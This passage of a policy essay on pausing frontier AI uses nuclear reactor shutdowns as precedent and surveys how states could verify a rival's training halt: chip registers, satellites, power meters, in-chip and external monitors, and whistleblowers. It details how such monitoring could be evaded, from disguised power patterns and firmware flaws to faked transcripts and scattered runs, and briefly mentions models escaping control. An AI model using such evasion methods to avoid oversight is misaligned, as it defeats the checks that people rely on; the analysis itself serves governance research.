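These cases show that a safety agency with clear legal power can stop expensive machinery quickly and keep it stopped for years. They are weaker evidence about rivalry, because other power stations could replace the lost electricity and nobody worried that shutting down a reactor in Pennsylvania would help the Soviet Union. Without FitzPatrick, for example, New York still had about eight times that plant's output in reserve.

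### The N Reactor at Hanford

The reactors that made weapons material are a closer parallel to frontier AI. The NRC had no authority over them. The Energy Department owned them, depended on their output and judged their safety itself.

The N Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, had made plutonium for warheads since 1963. It also supplied 860 megawatts of electricity. Like the Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, it used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to cool the fuel, and it had no thick containment dome. A month after the explosion, Energy Secretary John Herrington asked six outside experts to review the N Reactor.

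The consultants found serious gaps. Physics Today (1987) reported that the reactor had no system for controlling hydrogen around its graphite, and that nobody had tested how it would behave if many of its roughly 1,000 metal tubes burst. The consultants generally thought the reactor could run safely into the 1990s after modifications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl, Violations Cited*. But their chairman, Louis Roddis, a former president of the power company Consolidated Edison, wanted it shut permanently "unless a positive determination is made" that national security required the plutonium (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 1986).

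Roddis's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a dangerous machine running. It would be a good rule for AI too. Officials would have to say what the country needed from a particular model and why a safer one couldn't provide it. When politicians make the race argument, they usually treat the rival's existence as enough to justify continuing.

The department did not adopt the rule. In December 1986 it announced a six-month shutdown for $50 million of safety work, the Christian Science Monitor's *Critics demand US shut down Hanford reactor permanently* reported. Officials ruled out a permanent closure because "we do not have the excess capacity" in weapons production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Shut Down, Modify Chernobyl-Like Reactor*.

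The reactor never ran again. In February 1988, about 14 months after saying it couldn't do without the reactor, the department decided to put it in "cold standby", from which a restart would take two to three years. By then the cost of the safety work had grown to $70 million, and the work was nearly finished. The Los Angeles Times' *Controversial Hanford Reactor to Be Mothballed* explains that most plutonium in new warheads came from old ones. So safety concerns stopped the reactor, but it stayed shut largely because the country turned out not to need it. Officials who say a machine is essential to national security may be wrong.

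### The Savannah River reactors

The department had less room for error at Savannah River in South Carolina, because the site's three working reactors, K, L and P, were the country's only source of tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons.

In August 1988 the staff restarting Savannah River's P reactor found that its reactivity, a measure of how readily the fuel sustains a chain reaction, was well below what they had calculated. The gap was about one and a half times larger than any the site had seen before, and they carried on without explaining it. GAO later testified that the reactor had not been out of control and nobody had been in danger. But the NRC's guidelines for commercial reactors, which were stricter than Savannah River's own procedures, would have required the staff to assess the gap immediately and shut the reactor down if they couldn't account for it. Physics Today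 described the episode in more alarming terms than GAO, because the operators had pulled the control rods further out when they should have pushed them in.

The Energy Department then kept all three reactors off while it worked on their safety. Its acting safety chief, Richard Starostecki, said in November that the site wasn't making enough progress to restart in December. Other problems had closed a weapons building near Denver, and a strike had shut a plant near Cincinnati. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that weapons production was at "a virtual halt".

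Outsiders also had influence here, though they couldn't give orders. GAO compared the department's practice with the NRC's, which made it hard for the department to defend its own rules as good enough. In the same year Congress created an independent board to review safety at weapons plants, but the board could only make recommendations. The decision to restart remained with the Energy Secretary, whose department also had to deliver the tritium.

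The Soviet Union had closed very few of its plutonium reactors by then, and Russia ran the last of them until 2010. Yet officials mostly discussed the loss in terms of what American weapons needed. The Los Angeles Times' *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs* quoted an Energy Department official who called it "a medium-range problem, not an imminent one" and a Defense Department official who saw no critical shortage in the next 12 months. Both expected trouble within a few years if the reactors stayed shut. They were asking whether the United States had enough tritium to deter an attack, which depended little on Soviet output in any given month.

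### How stockpiles paid for the halt

The department had time because tritium and plutonium decay slowly. Half of any stock of tritium decays in about 12.3 years, a loss of roughly 5.5% a year. With no production, the United States would still have had about 84% of its tritium after three years. The main plutonium isotope used in weapons takes about 24,000 years to decay by half.

If a government retires warheads faster than its tritium decays, it can refill its remaining weapons with tritium from the retired ones and needs no new supply. This is roughly what happened in the United States. GAO (1991) reported that military requirements had fallen sharply between 1988 and 1990, and that the Energy Department's own analyses showed it had enough tritium without starting any reactor. GAO argued that the department could use the time to settle its safety problems. John Tuck, the department's undersecretary,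 still disputed that the K reactor's restart could wait (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Supplies of Tritium Gas Held Adequate*).

Energy Secretary James Watkins authorised the K reactor's restart in December 1991, more than three years after the halt began. Trouble with the safety rods delayed the restart, and later that month the cooling system leaked radioactive water into a stream, according to *Radioactivity leaks into US river*, an article in the campaigning newspaper Green Left. The reactor never returned to regular production. The United States made no new tritium for its weapons until 2003, when a civilian power reactor began producing it.

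Supporters of an AI pause should be careful with this example. The reactors stayed shut mainly because the end of the Cold War let both sides cut their arsenals. If the rivalry had continued at full strength, the department would have been under far more pressure to restart them before they were ready. But the decisions to shut them were made before the Cold War ended, in 1986 and 1988, when officials still expected to need the material.

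Existing AI models are a kind of stockpile, because they keep working when development stops. A hospital or a software company could keep using last year's model. In competition with a rival, though, models lose value much faster than tritium does. A seven-month halt could erase the whole American lead, while only about 3% of a tritium stock would decay in that time.

### Dangerous reactors in other countries

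After Chernobyl, European governments also worried about reactors they didn't control. They tried two approaches, and the one that included money and a reward achieved much more.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, covers civil reactors and relies on peer review. Each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations. The other parties read it, send questions and discuss the answers at a meeting held at least every three years. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, calls this an "incentive" convention with a "non-coercive" review. It counted 98 parties in December 2025.

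Members of the convention are meant to shut down any reactor they can't bring up to standard, but each country decides when, and may take its energy supply and economy into account. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, points out that the convention has no provisions for verification. Peer review can spread good practice and embarrass a government, but it can't force that government to shut down a reactor it wants to keep. An AI agreement modelled on the convention might therefore get members to share test results, but it probably wouldn't stop a model that one of them considered vital.

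The European Union had more to offer because Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia wanted to join. Together they had eight Soviet-designed reactors that experts thought could not be upgraded adequately, including two of the Chernobyl type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The EU made closing them early a condition of membership and helped pay for it. Its aid came to €2.85 billion for 1999 to 2013, or about €360 million a reactor, according to the Court of Accounts of the Republic of Moldova's *ECA special report 16/2011 on EU financial assistance* (2012).

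OSW's *Decommissioning of nuclear power plants a growing problem for the EU* (2012) reports that the three countries closed all eight reactors as agreed, but that dismantling them ran late and over budget. The European Court of Auditors (2016) blamed the funding programmes for giving the countries too little reason to finish on time. The governments had to close the reactors to get something they badly wanted, but once they had it, they lost little by dismantling slowly. Anyone who rewards a state for halting AI development should hold back part of the reward until the state has met all its obligations.

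The closures were a large sacrifice for Lithuania, which got most of its electricity from Ignalina. But the countries closing reactors were small and were joining a richer bloc that would protect their interests afterwards. China and the United States can offer each other trade, chips or restraint, but nothing like membership in such a bloc.

### From reactors to models

Reactors are easier to stop than AI models partly because a reactor accident does most of its harm nearby. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, but it fell most heavily on the region around the plant. A state that closes a dangerous reactor protects its own people first, whatever its rival does. Closing the N Reactor removed the risk of an accident at Hanford even though similar reactors kept running in Siberia. A model that escapes control can attack computers in any country, so a state that halts its own model removes only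 part of the danger to its people.

Nuclear engineers also had settled standards. Denton could point to a design rule, say how the calculation broke it and describe what would fix it. AI has no standards as firm, although the jailbreak scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting might become a start. A misaligned model looks more like the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom than the weak pipes of 1979, because auditors would have to decide whether they could trust its future behaviour. The 1979 halts lasted up to five months, and the one at Peach Bottom lasted two years. A seven-month lead would outlast only the shorter halts, so an AI regulator would need to decide, before stopping anything, what evidence would restore trust.

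The department that needed plutonium and tritium from the weapons reactors also judged whether it was safe to make them, and it changed its practice only after Chernobyl and a badly handled start-up. A defence ministry that relies on a frontier model would have the same conflict of interest, so the model's auditors should report to someone who doesn't need the model.

Unlike a reactor, an AI model can be copied, and this may be the hardest difference to deal with. Once workers had removed the N Reactor's fuel, nobody could have restarted it in less than about two years, and no foreign government could have stolen it and run it at home. A developer can restart a halted model within hours from a copy of its weights. This helps a country that wants to resume quickly if its rival gets ahead, but a thief who obtained a copy could run the model throughout the halt.

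## How each side could check that the other has stopped

A government that joined a mutual halt would want to know whether its rival had stopped. American scientists could check Gorbachev's nuclear test halt with earthquake sensors, but nobody could check the ban on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Earthquake sensors can't detect the training of an AI model, but training needs thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and these take up space, use a lot of power and need people to look after them.

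The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, has studied verification, or how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. According to its *Summary* (2026), it helps to know where the AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate four ways to cheat:

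- a developer reports a training run but lies about what it did
- a developer reports a forbidden run truthfully and hopes that nobody notices
- a developer uses a known data centre for work it doesn't report
- a developer uses a data centre that nobody knows about

A state that wants to cheat needs only one way around the checks, so a set of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. If the halt covers all frontier training, a state that reported a large run would be admitting a violation. It would more likely train in secret, either in a hidden data centre or in a known one, since most known ones would still be running existing models for customers.

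### How many chips a run needs

The number of chips a training run needs is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP one chip can do in the time available. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice it averages about 4 × 10¹⁴ because it spends much of its time waiting for data. In 100 days, one H100 does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes roughly 29,000 of them.

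Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). At that rate:

| Size of run | Time | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 days | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 year | 7,900 | 8 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 100 days | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 year | 790 | 0.8 MW |

Newer chips do more work each, so a run on the latest hardware would need fewer of them.

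The smaller run is much easier to hide. It needs a tenth of the chips, so the cheat has fewer to buy or divert, and it fits in a building that looks ordinary from outside. It may also be enough to stay close to the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, and Epoch's compute estimate for it is equivalent to about 1,700 H100s running for 100 days. But catching up takes less compute than leading, so a cheat that wanted to take the lead would probably need the larger run, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding.

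### Keeping count of the chips

A chip register would record the serial number, owner and location of every AI chip from the factory until someone destroys it. Inspectors would visit a random sample to check that the chips are where their owners say. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue that governments should track chips instead of data centres, because they can't be sure of finding every data centre.

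This is feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC does nearly all the advanced manufacturing and packaging, three firms make the special memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They don't expect anyone to be able to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

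Older chips would be the main gap in a register of AI chips. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could do more than 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. The untraced chips are probably scattered among many small owners, so this is an upper limit on what a cheat might have, but a register would still start out missing many chips.

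Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are either. Epoch has traced only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites. A register would also have to cover the output of China's own chip factories, and only Beijing could let inspectors in to count it.

### Satellites and electricity records

Analysts can use satellites to find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which would look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

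Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, including one of 3.2 MW. The 10²⁵ FLOP run in the table above would need a site of about that size.

Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also have a steady load, and a foreign government would need the local power company to hand over its records. Scher and Thiergart estimate that there are about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

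These limits apply to a site that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state might be able to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so even the run of 29,000 chips could go undetected. They note that their 10 MW figure rests on one open study and that intelligence agencies may see more.

A satellite also can't tell whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions. Someone has to get closer.

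### Inspectors inside the building

Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and look for hidden rooms. They can also install cameras that reveal tampering, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. If the owner doesn't want foreigners in the data centre, it could send the servers selected for inspection to a neutral site. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the starting point for much of the later research, suggests this option and notes that technicians could remove the storage drives first.

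In the simplest kind of halt, the chips aren't used. As a last resort, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), states could switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from the rival state confirm it. Inspections could start quickly because checking that a machine has no power requires no new technology. A visit alone, however, doesn't show what the chips were doing the month before.

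The disadvantage of a general shutdown is that it would close down existing AI services as well as stop new training. Two governments could limit the damage by switching off only the clusters they had built for the largest training runs, but they would still need equipment to monitor the clusters left running.

### Monitors in the chips

In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, briefly freezes the chip at random moments and records a fingerprint of the part of the model's weights in its memory. Nobody can turn the fingerprint back into weights, so it reveals no secrets. But if an inspector later finds a fingerprint, the chip's owner has to produce the training run it came from.

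Inspectors need to examine only a small sample. If a fraction *q* of a country's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, the chance of finding at least one of them in *s* random inspections is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*

A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year would need about 4,000 H100s if the chips worked at full speed, as Shavit assumes. That is 4% of the chips in a country with 100,000 of them. If each chip takes a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips used in the run will have taken one in any given month, so the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a fingerprint from the run (*q*) is about 3.8%. Inspecting 60 chips a year would then give a 90% chance of catching the run. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would use only 314 chips, and inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year to have the same chance of catching it.

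Shavit estimated that monitoring the whole world for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed a world stock of 10 million advanced chips. With today's 20 million, the same calculation gives about 470 inspectors, still a modest number for governments that spend billions on their armed forces.

The weak point is the chip itself, because the operator has it in the building for years and can try to disable the recording. Shavit expects physical tampering to leave marks that an inspector would notice, but exploiting a software flaw might leave none. Baker and colleagues note that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for this sort of secure computing. If a design flaw were found in AI chips after a halt had begun, replacing them might be the only remedy. Replacing four million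 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

China would also suspect a back door in the most widely used chips, because an American company designs them and writes their firmware. The United States would suspect one in a Chinese chip.

A more ambitious version puts each chip in a sealed box with a second processor that monitors it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of this design, called flexHEG. The second processor could prove to an outsider that the chip had stayed within agreed limits without revealing the model, or it could block forbidden work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the system into new chips and adding it to existing ones.

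A flexHEG device that can block forbidden work can also block permitted work, so a hostile government might use it to cripple the other side's data centres. Requiring several parties to approve each block would reduce that risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described flexHEGs as conceptual.

### Monitors outside the chips

External devices avoid the need to trust the chip. The simplest is a power meter on the building's supply cable. In each step of a training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then use less power while they exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Serving customers produces no steady rhythm because their requests arrive at random.

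In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe software they wrote to follow that rhythm even when it drifts. It detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the software still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. Small training experiments suggested that a model trained with this disguise would need 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same quality.

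These results come from simulated data centres. The meter also reacts to any other machinery with a similar rhythm, and it detects only training in which the chips work in step.

Sensors close to the chip pick up more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a probe on a chip's power cable to separate training from other work, with 97% accuracy according to Kimpson and colleagues. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reported measurements from a real Nvidia H200. That is better evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't show that the method would work in a building with 29,000 chips.

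Network taps copy the data that passes between machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposed "digital perimeters" around a cluster, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record everything entering or leaving a data centre. The device would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out. If the cheat wants to run the model somewhere else, that is nearly as useful as preventing the training, which the device wouldn't do directly. Taps between individual chips would reveal far more, but engineers would have to redesign some of the equipment around the chips to fit the taps.

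Governments could also limit how fast chips exchange data. Training across many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer's question almost by itself. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a MIRI paper, reports experiments in which limits on these links distinguished training from ordinary use. An inspector would then have to check only that nobody had removed the limits, without reading any data.

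### Repeating part of the work

Inspectors can check a developer's account of a training run by repeating a small part of it. The developer keeps a transcript containing the training data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way. The inspectors choose two consecutive copies at random, train the earlier one on the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the later one. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, but repeating a few random parts is enough to make lying risky.

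The match is never perfect, because small differences between machines change the results slightly, so the check has to allow for small mismatches. A developer might exploit this tolerance by inventing a transcript for a run that never took place. Researchers have tests for some fake transcripts, but Baker and colleagues list the general problem as unsolved.

Repetition also checks only the work a developer has reported. To find unreported work, inspectors would combine repetition with a power meter. If the reported work should keep the chips busy 60% of the time, but the meter shows them busy 95% of the time, more than a third of their activity is unexplained.

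During a halt, inspectors would use this method mostly on models that were answering customers. They would run the approved model on a sample of recorded questions and check whether its answers matched the recorded ones. If they didn't, the data centre might be running a different model or doing something else.

MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) combines these pieces into a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. Network taps record what the chips do, and machines with no connection to the outside world rerun samples of that work. Neither government has to trust a chip supplied by the other, because each uses its own small, simple devices for the critical steps. But the working paper assumes that guards and inspectors can keep people from rewiring the equipment.

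Anyone who repeats the work needs access to the model and to users' data, both extremely sensitive. Baker and colleagues suggest putting the testing computers in a room that both sides guard. The inspecting government supplies the machines, and the developer controls the exits, so that little more than a pass or fail leaves the room. Harack (2026) is optimistic in *AI Verification* that tools of this kind can check compliance without exposing secrets. UK AISI's pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined is a small precedent.

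### People who talk

A large training run involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose that an agreement let employees see what their employer has reported, give them regular private meetings with inspectors, and pay them for reporting violations. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their answers.

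The more people know about a secret run, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore use a small group of people it had vetted and could watch. As AI takes over more of the research, that group can get smaller.

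Speaking out is more dangerous in China, so the United States would have to rely more on its intelligence agencies, which can recruit sources and intercept messages without China's consent. Sources may come forward late, as defectors from the Soviet germ programme did. An agency that publishes its evidence may also lose the source, but if it keeps the evidence secret, other governments may think the United States is making an excuse to leave the agreement.

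### What governments could use now

Baker and colleagues judge that methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They think operators could probably get round the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. Several groups have begun testing equipment since their July 2025 report.

| Method | Ready now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | yes | reliable detection below 10 MW |
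| Intelligence agencies | yes | evidence that other states will accept |
| Switching chips off under inspection | yes, if both sides agree | willingness to lose the income |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | soon, if both sides agree | protection for people who speak |
| Chip register | partly | owners and locations of older chips |
| Power meters and network taps | under test | trials in a large working data centre |
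| Repeating samples of work | under test | a defence against invented transcripts |
| Sealed or built-in monitors | no | hardware that both sides trust |

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system the hardware firm is building to repeat samples of work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring devices to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team attacks them and publishes the results, including the failures. These are the companies' own descriptions of their work, though it is a good sign that the attacking team controls the test plan. Amodo also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of development.

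Spending on verification hardware has been small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. A government serious about a mutual halt could multiply those budgets at very little cost, without waiting for China to agree.

If a halt began next month, the two governments would have to rely on satellites, spies, willing witnesses and switched-off machines. They would have a fair chance of noticing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a new or unusual building, but would probably miss one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

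### Finding a hidden run in time

The IAEA aims for "timely detection", which means discovering that a state has diverted nuclear material before the state could turn it into a weapon. A check on AI training has to meet the same standard.

Suppose all the methods together give a 30% chance each month of finding a hidden run. The chance of missing it for *n* months is 0.7^*n*, so the chance of having found it grows like this:

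| Months since the run began | Chance that someone has found it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 6 | 88% |
| 12 | 99% |

The 88% figure is reassuring only if cheating takes more than six months. A 100-day run would have about a 31% chance of finishing unnoticed.

Adding a second method that also has a 30% chance of detection each month, and that the same trick can't defeat, raises the combined monthly chance to 51%. The chance of detection then reaches 88% after three months instead of six. This is a good reason to use several imperfect methods, and it explains why Baker and colleagues want up to six independent layers.

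A state that cheats could train a model quickly at a large site or slowly at a small one. With 96,000 chips it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, but the site would draw nearly 100 MW and be hard to hide. With 7,900 chips the run would take a year, in a building too small for satellites to pick out reliably. If the smaller site cut the chance of detection to 5% a month, the state would more likely than not finish the run undetected.

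The state that kept its promise also needs time to respond. Suppose the United States stopped with a seven-month lead and China secretly continued at its usual pace. If the United States found out after three months, it would still be four months ahead. If it found out after six, it would be only one month ahead and would have to restart its own training at once. A secret programme would probably move more slowly than an open one, because it couldn't use most of the country's chips or researchers. That would give the state that stopped some extra time, though nobody can say how much.

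### False alarms

A very sensitive check can also break an agreement by raising false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues set their full-day test to flag an innocent data centre 0.1% of the time. If inspectors ran the test every day at 500 large data centres, they would get about 180 false alarms a year.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if one side treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. It recommends first testing the equipment to learn what normally sets it off, then agreeing on a procedure for deciding whether each alarm came from error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring of the site, and only then ask for a temporary shutdown or impose a penalty.

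Each step takes time, which a cheating state could use to continue its work. A procedure that took two months to reach a conclusion would use up much of a seven-month lead. The two governments would do better to agree to shut down any suspicious cluster immediately for a few days while inspectors examine it. This would prevent a guilty operator from finishing its run during the investigation and would cost an innocent one only a little money.

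### Military sites

Both countries have data centres that they won't open to a rival, because their armed forces and intelligence agencies use them for secret work. An agreement that required inspections of every data centre would probably fail for that reason alone.

The obvious compromise is to exempt a fixed number of chips. The exemption has to be small, since 2,900 H100s are enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and 29,000 are enough for 10²⁶. A chip register could help enforce the limit by counting the chips that enter the secret sites, even if nobody may see what happens there, but it couldn't count older chips already inside.

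A power meter outside the fence might show whether a large training run was under way without revealing the model or the data. Military officials could still object, because a rival would learn from the pattern of power use when the site was busy. Militaries have accepted comparable disclosures before. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

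### Smaller runs and scattered ones

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If that requirement falls by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, and the number of chips needed will fall from 29,000 to about 3,200. Satellites might find the larger run but would probably miss the smaller one, and better chips make detection even harder.

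For that reason Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent a particular capability forever. They see verification as a way to gain time to build defences. Governments could gain more time by also restricting research on algorithms, but research is much harder to monitor than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher concedes that some aren't ready to use and that others may turn out to be undesirable. A government that searched researchers' homes and read their code could easily abuse those powers.

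A cheating state can also spread a training run over many small sites. Twenty-nine buildings with 1,000 chips each could in principle do the work of one building with 29,000, and each would look like a hospital or a hotel from outside. Training across distant sites is slower because the chips exchange data over longer links with less bandwidth, but the methods are improving.

Spreading chips across many sites works much better against satellites than against a chip register. A state that cheats still needs 29,000 unregistered chips, however many buildings it uses. It also needs technicians, suppliers and managers at every site, any of whom might reveal the work. If governments expect training across scattered sites to become practical, they should spend more on tracking chips and protecting witnesses than on better satellite analysis.

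### Progress without a large training run

Most of these methods are meant to detect training, but developers can also make progress by running models they already have. METR estimates that AI assistance already accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. During a halt on training, both countries could keep running their best models day and night to develop new algorithms and produce material for the next training run, so capabilities might jump when the halt ended.

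The boundary between training and use is also less clear than it was when Shavit wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeeded. Much of the computation goes into the attempts, which from outside look much like answering customers' requests. A power meter set to recognize the pattern of ordinary training might not detect reinforcement learning, and slow links between chips would hinder it less than they hinder ordinary training.

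Inspectors could regenerate a sample of a model's answers to confirm that a developer was using only an approved model for its internal research. Amodo gives this as an example of a claim its tools might check. But the check wouldn't show what the model was working on. To learn that, inspectors would have to read the developer's research requests, which are among its most valuable secrets.

Switching the chips off would stop this kind of progress, but it would also shut down services that people already rely on. Amodei's embedded evaluators could be a less drastic check, since they would see how a company uses its models. For a mutual halt, though, the US and Chinese governments would have to believe what evaluators reported from inside each other's companies, and each would probably insist on sending some of its own.

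## Arrangements that tie a halt to what rivals do

If a government can check, even roughly, what a rival is doing, it can make its own halt depend on what it finds. Proposals for doing this range from a stop of a few weeks in one country to a treaty lasting decades, and one relies on threats instead of an agreement. The table compares six designs.

| Design | Trigger | What stops | Who checks | What happens to a violator | How it ends |
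|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short national halt | a dangerous test result, or safety work falling behind | one model or one stage of development | domestic auditors | fines | on a fixed date, unless officials renew it |
| Amodei's three steps | AI improving faster than safety work | nothing completely, but progress slows | evaluators inside companies, later governments | nothing while the steps are voluntary | no stated end |
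| Conditional offer | a matching step by the rival | whatever both sides have named | each side, with agreed checks and its own spies | the other side resumes | when either side stops matching |
| Treaty capping training | entry into force | large training runs and some research | a joint body and both governments | sanctions, then action to disrupt the work | when the parties judge development safe |
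| Threatened sabotage | a rival's bid for dominance | the rival's project | intelligence agencies | sabotage, possibly a military attack | no end while the rivalry lasts |
| Tools first | nothing | nothing yet | engineers testing the equipment | nothing | when the tools work |

### A short halt with a fixed end

A state can limit the disadvantage of a unilateral pause by setting an end date in advance. Officials stop a model or a stage of development for a few weeks, and work then resumes unless they review the evidence and decide to extend the pause. The review can also consider whether the rival has slowed down.

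Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is a company's version of this. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has also held back general releases of new frontier models, with no end date, until it gets better at flagging misuse. Neither decision binds other developers, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

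How much time a halt gains depends heavily on which work stops. Lifland gives estimates from a computer model of AI progress. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. If it kept this up while AI was speeding up AI development, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei's proposed legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these figures are very uncertain.

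Earlier, *f* stood for the share of normal progress that continues during a halt. Losing two or three days out of 42 implies that *f* is about 0.94. If so, Anthropic gives up almost none of its lead by delaying but also gains almost no time, though the security work may still make the delay worthwhile.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to about 85 km/h. He supposes that self-improving AI might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

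He is right that a few weeks won't solve a problem that needs years of research. A short halt suits a fault that engineers can find and fix, such as the Fable 5 jailbreak. Officials could keep renewing it, but five six-week halts in a row would use up almost all of a seven-month lead. An automatic end is also a bad rule for a model that has failed a test, because the model could return to use with the fault unfixed.

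### Amodei's three steps

Under Amodei's plan of September 2026, development slows but doesn't stop. Frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, a step Anthropic committed to unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The United States and other democracies would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent they could verify compliance. The steps don't have to happen strictly in that order.

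*The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, covers several possible global agreements described by Amodei. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still, and a substantial limit on the overall rate of development would be hardest.

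He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. The leading country would do even better than he suggests. If the United States is seven months ahead and both countries halve their pace, China needs 14 months to reach the current American level. Chinese negotiators would surely notice that a mutual speed limit would double the American lead in months.

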